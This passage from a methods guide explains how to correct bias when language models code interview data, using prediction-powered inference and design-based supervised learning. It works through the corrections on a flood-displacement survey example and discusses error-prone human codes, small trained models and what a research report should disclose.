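Pooling the groups would ruin the correction. Applying the average correction of 7.5 points to both would give 34.5% and 25.5%, leaving the false nine-point gap unchanged. Overwriting the model's codes in the sample with the human ones before comparing them would also ruin it. The two sets of codes would then match perfectly and the correction would be zero, but the model's errors would remain in the data for the other 1,000 households in each group.

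### Two general methods

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general form of this calculation, which survey statisticians have long known as the difference estimator. Let $f$ be the model's code for a household and $Y$ the human code, each 1 or 0. With $N$ households that only the model coded and $n$ that people coded too, the estimated share is

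$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the model's share, and the second is its average error in the hand-coded sample. The 95% range is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the errors and $\sigma^2_f$ that of the model's codes. For the displaced households these are 0.12 × 0.88 and 0.18 × 0.82, which gives the 5.1 points in the table.

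The basic method assumes that the hand-coded households are a random draw from the same population as the rest, and that they were not used to train the model or adjust its prompt. If the team kept rewording its prompt until the model's codes matched the 200 hand codes, the model would be more accurate on those households than on the others, and the correction would be too small.

A bad model can make the result less certain than the hand codes alone. Suppose a model misses half the cases and wrongly flags the same number of other households. Its total of 30% is right, but its errors vary so much that the range widens from ±6.4 to ±8.1 points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight $\lambda$, calculated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight here is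 about 0.24, which narrows the range to ±6.1 points.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) propose in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, gives each household a corrected value:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction of the human code from the model's code and facts about the household, learned from other hand-coded households. $R_i$ is 1 if people coded the household and 0 if they did not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing it for hand coding. In the example $\pi_i$ is 200/1,200, or one in six, so each error in the sample counts six times. If the prediction is the model's own code, a case the model missed in the sample gets the value 6. That value makes no sense for one household, but the 24 missed cases together add 144 to the displaced group's total, which is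 12% of 1,200.

The team can use these values in a regression, for example to compare displaced and settled households of the same size. It can also hand-code a larger share of interviews from some kinds of household than from others. But it has to know every $\pi_i$, and none may be zero. If a researcher picks the interviews that look interesting, nobody knows the probabilities and the guarantee no longer holds.

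In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model coded texts correctly 90% of the time, but 95% confidence intervals based on its codes contained the true answer only 40% of the time. They also used a model that was right 78% of the time to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of 500 texts, and its estimate was off by nine percentage points. Combining the model's codes with 100 hand codes removed the bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand codes alone. For toxic language, where the model was right 57% of the time, the combination reduced the typical error by only 0.1 points.

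### How much the corrections help

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, tested both methods on regressions with four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer than a small hand-coded sample to the result of coding every text by hand. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on one collection it did worse than the hand codes alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand codes.

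In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, while combining human and model labels without correction gave them 30% to 40% of the time. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method cut false positives to the expected level, but increased the share of real effects that were missed by up to 60 percentage points.

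These results are compatible. Baumann and colleagues scored whether each test correctly found a statistically significant effect, and an estimate close to the truth can still fail such a test if its range is too wide. With a range of ±6.3 points, the flood team would usually miss a real gap of four points, so it should publish the range and not write that the groups "do not differ".

### When the human codes are wrong too

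Both methods correct the model's codes towards the human ones. If the people coding the sample read the same faulty English as the model, they will repeat the errors in it. Suppose the recogniser dropped the "not" from the answers of a third of the displaced households that got no seed. The transcripts then show 20% without seed instead of 30%. The model's codes give 18% and the human codes give 20%, so the method adjusts the figure to 20%, give or take 3.1 points. The true figure of 30% lies well outside that range, which is also narrower than the one in the correct example.

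The people coding the sample therefore have to listen to the recordings. Listening to 400 ten-second answers to one question takes 67 minutes. But if the code could apply anywhere in a half-hour interview, they would have to listen to all 400 interviews, which takes 200 hours. They also shouldn't search the transcript for the relevant passage, because the speech recogniser may have left it out.

Careful coders still make mistakes. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated two coders who tended to err on the same difficult items. A majority vote didn't help because it kept their shared errors. In regressions, the 95% ranges never contained the true answer. For simple proportions, the errors nearly cancelled out on average, but the ranges were still too narrow and contained the true value 43% to 82% of the time.

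They propose a second correction. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert decides the labels for a random part of it, which includes more of the items on which the coders disagree but also some on which they agree. Any errors the expert makes carry over into the result. The flood team could have some coders label many interviews from the English text and have listeners recode some of those interviews from the recordings. However, the simulations used 50,000 items, of which experts decided about 500 to 1,250. A quarter of 200 households is only 50, so a project of this size should have listeners recode the whole sample.

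### Whether to train a small model instead

A team needs good human codes to check a language model for bias, and it could use the same codes to train a small model of its own. Ashwin and colleagues made this argument after their Rohingya study, where the small models were right 96.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 90.9% of the time. Adding the small models' codes to the human ones also narrowed the ranges without noticeably changing the results. They called a small model "preferable" in 2023 but changed this to "may be preferable" in the journal version.

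Newer language models may need fewer human codes than small trained models do. The sociologists had 789 coded interviews, almost four times as many as the flood project has in total, so a small model trained on the flood interviews would have only a handful of examples of a rare code to learn from. A language model can start from a written definition, so the team needs human codes only to check and correct its output. Chew and Williams cite Törnberg (2025), in which language models labelled political social media posts better than both expert coders and small trained models. But short political posts are much easier to label than translated interviews with refugees, and a model that is more accurate on average can still make errors that differ between groups.

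A team can use both a small model and language models. In design-based supervised learning, the prediction $\hat{g}_i$ comes from a small model trained on the human codes, and that model can take the codes of several language models as inputs. Training a small model from scratch makes most sense for an organisation that asks the same questions in thousands of interviews. The flood team would do better with a language model and a hand-coded sample. A small model trained on faulty English would also learn from the faults.

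### What the report should state

Readers need enough detail to judge the results and to know what nobody checked. For the original 200 interviews, the statement might read:

> We transcribed interviews in two dialects with Tool B, version 2.1, from 3 to 14 March. Four speakers of the dialects checked 300 random segments against the recordings. They found serious errors in 2 of 150 segments in the northern dialect and 4 of 150 in the southern. Listeners also checked all 30 quotations and corrected three. Ten answers about seed remain unclear. We will delete the recordings on 31 December 2028.

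The statement should also name the translation and coding models, with versions and dates, and give separate error rates for women and men if the report compares the two groups. Readers can see from the deletion date how long anyone can still settle a dispute by listening to the recordings. Keeping recordings longer helps with corrections but prolongs the privacy risk, so the date has to fit what respondents agreed to.

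Prompts, including those the team tried and dropped, belong in the report or an appendix. Baumann and colleagues found that by choosing among the models they tested and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Settling the prompt before looking at the results removes the temptation to choose one for the result it gives.

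Published studies often leave out such details. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies. People had checked the AI output in 97% of them, but 75% reported no model settings and 45% did not state whether they had used a website, a programming interface or a local model. Researchers have begun to write checklists for reporting AI use. The *COREQ+LLM* project is extending a widely used 2007 checklist for interview studies, with the help of 141 experts. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) have published *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist for the behavioural and social sciences.

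In a large American study, *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to code 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 community health centres. The table compares the checklist with the main text of their article, as an example of current practice.

| Item | *GUIDE-LLM* | Ronaghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, version and date | Main item | Model names, without exact versions or dates of use |
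| Interview languages | No separate item | Not stated |
| Who checked what | Main item | Researchers compared a trial with manual coding; a script checked quotations |
| Sample size and selection | Main item | Six interviews and four of 19 codes; selection not explained |
| Error rates by group | Optional item on differences between groups or languages | None |
| Unresolved passages | Only how reviewers settled disagreements | Not stated |
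| How long recordings are kept | Only what the AI provider retains | Not stated |

The checklist mentions transcription and translation as uses of AI, but has no item on whether reviewers listened to the recordings. A team could complete it after checking only English text.

Ronaghi and colleagues left out error rates partly because they argue that qualitative analysis has no single right answer. They accepted the method once its results differed from manual coding about as much as two researchers' results would differ. In their trial, the model favoured positive accounts, so they added questions about barriers. It also treated one person's remark as true of a whole health centre, so researchers often went back to the transcripts. They estimate that coding everything by hand would have taken one person nearly two years.

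That is a reasonable standard for the team's aim of gathering ideas to improve a diabetes programme. It is weaker support for a finding that is in effect a count, such as staff retention being a problem at all 12 centres. The script confirmed that each quotation was in the transcript, but the article does not state how the team made the transcripts or whether anyone compared them with the recordings. One of the four research teams worked in Puerto Rico, so some interviews may have been in Spanish, and readers can't tell whether any quotations are translations.
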